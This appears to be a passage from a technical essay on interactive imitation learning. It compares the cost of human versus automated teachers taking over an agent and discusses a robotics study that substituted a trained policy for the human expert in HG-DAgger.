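At one minute per answer, a human expert would need 50 hours to give the 3,000 answers that cost $0.67 in total on HotpotQA. Random takeovers are good enough when the teacher is nearly free, but with a human expert it would matter much more which states the agent asked about. It would probably still make sense to ask her for several turns in a row, because reading the history before her first answer is a switching cost like the driver's.

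A model may be able to replace the human expert when only skill matters. *TILDE* (2026) tested this with robots, using a trained policy instead of the human who takes over in HG-DAgger. The policy sometimes recovered less often than a human would, but it collected usable episodes 1.5 to 2 times as fast. With twice as many episodes, the robot learned about as well as it had from the human. The experiment measured only whether the robot completed its task, so it does not show that a model could stand in for someone's preferences. A developer could use a model to teach the skill and ask the owner only about choices that depend on what she wants, but the agent would then have to recognise those choices.
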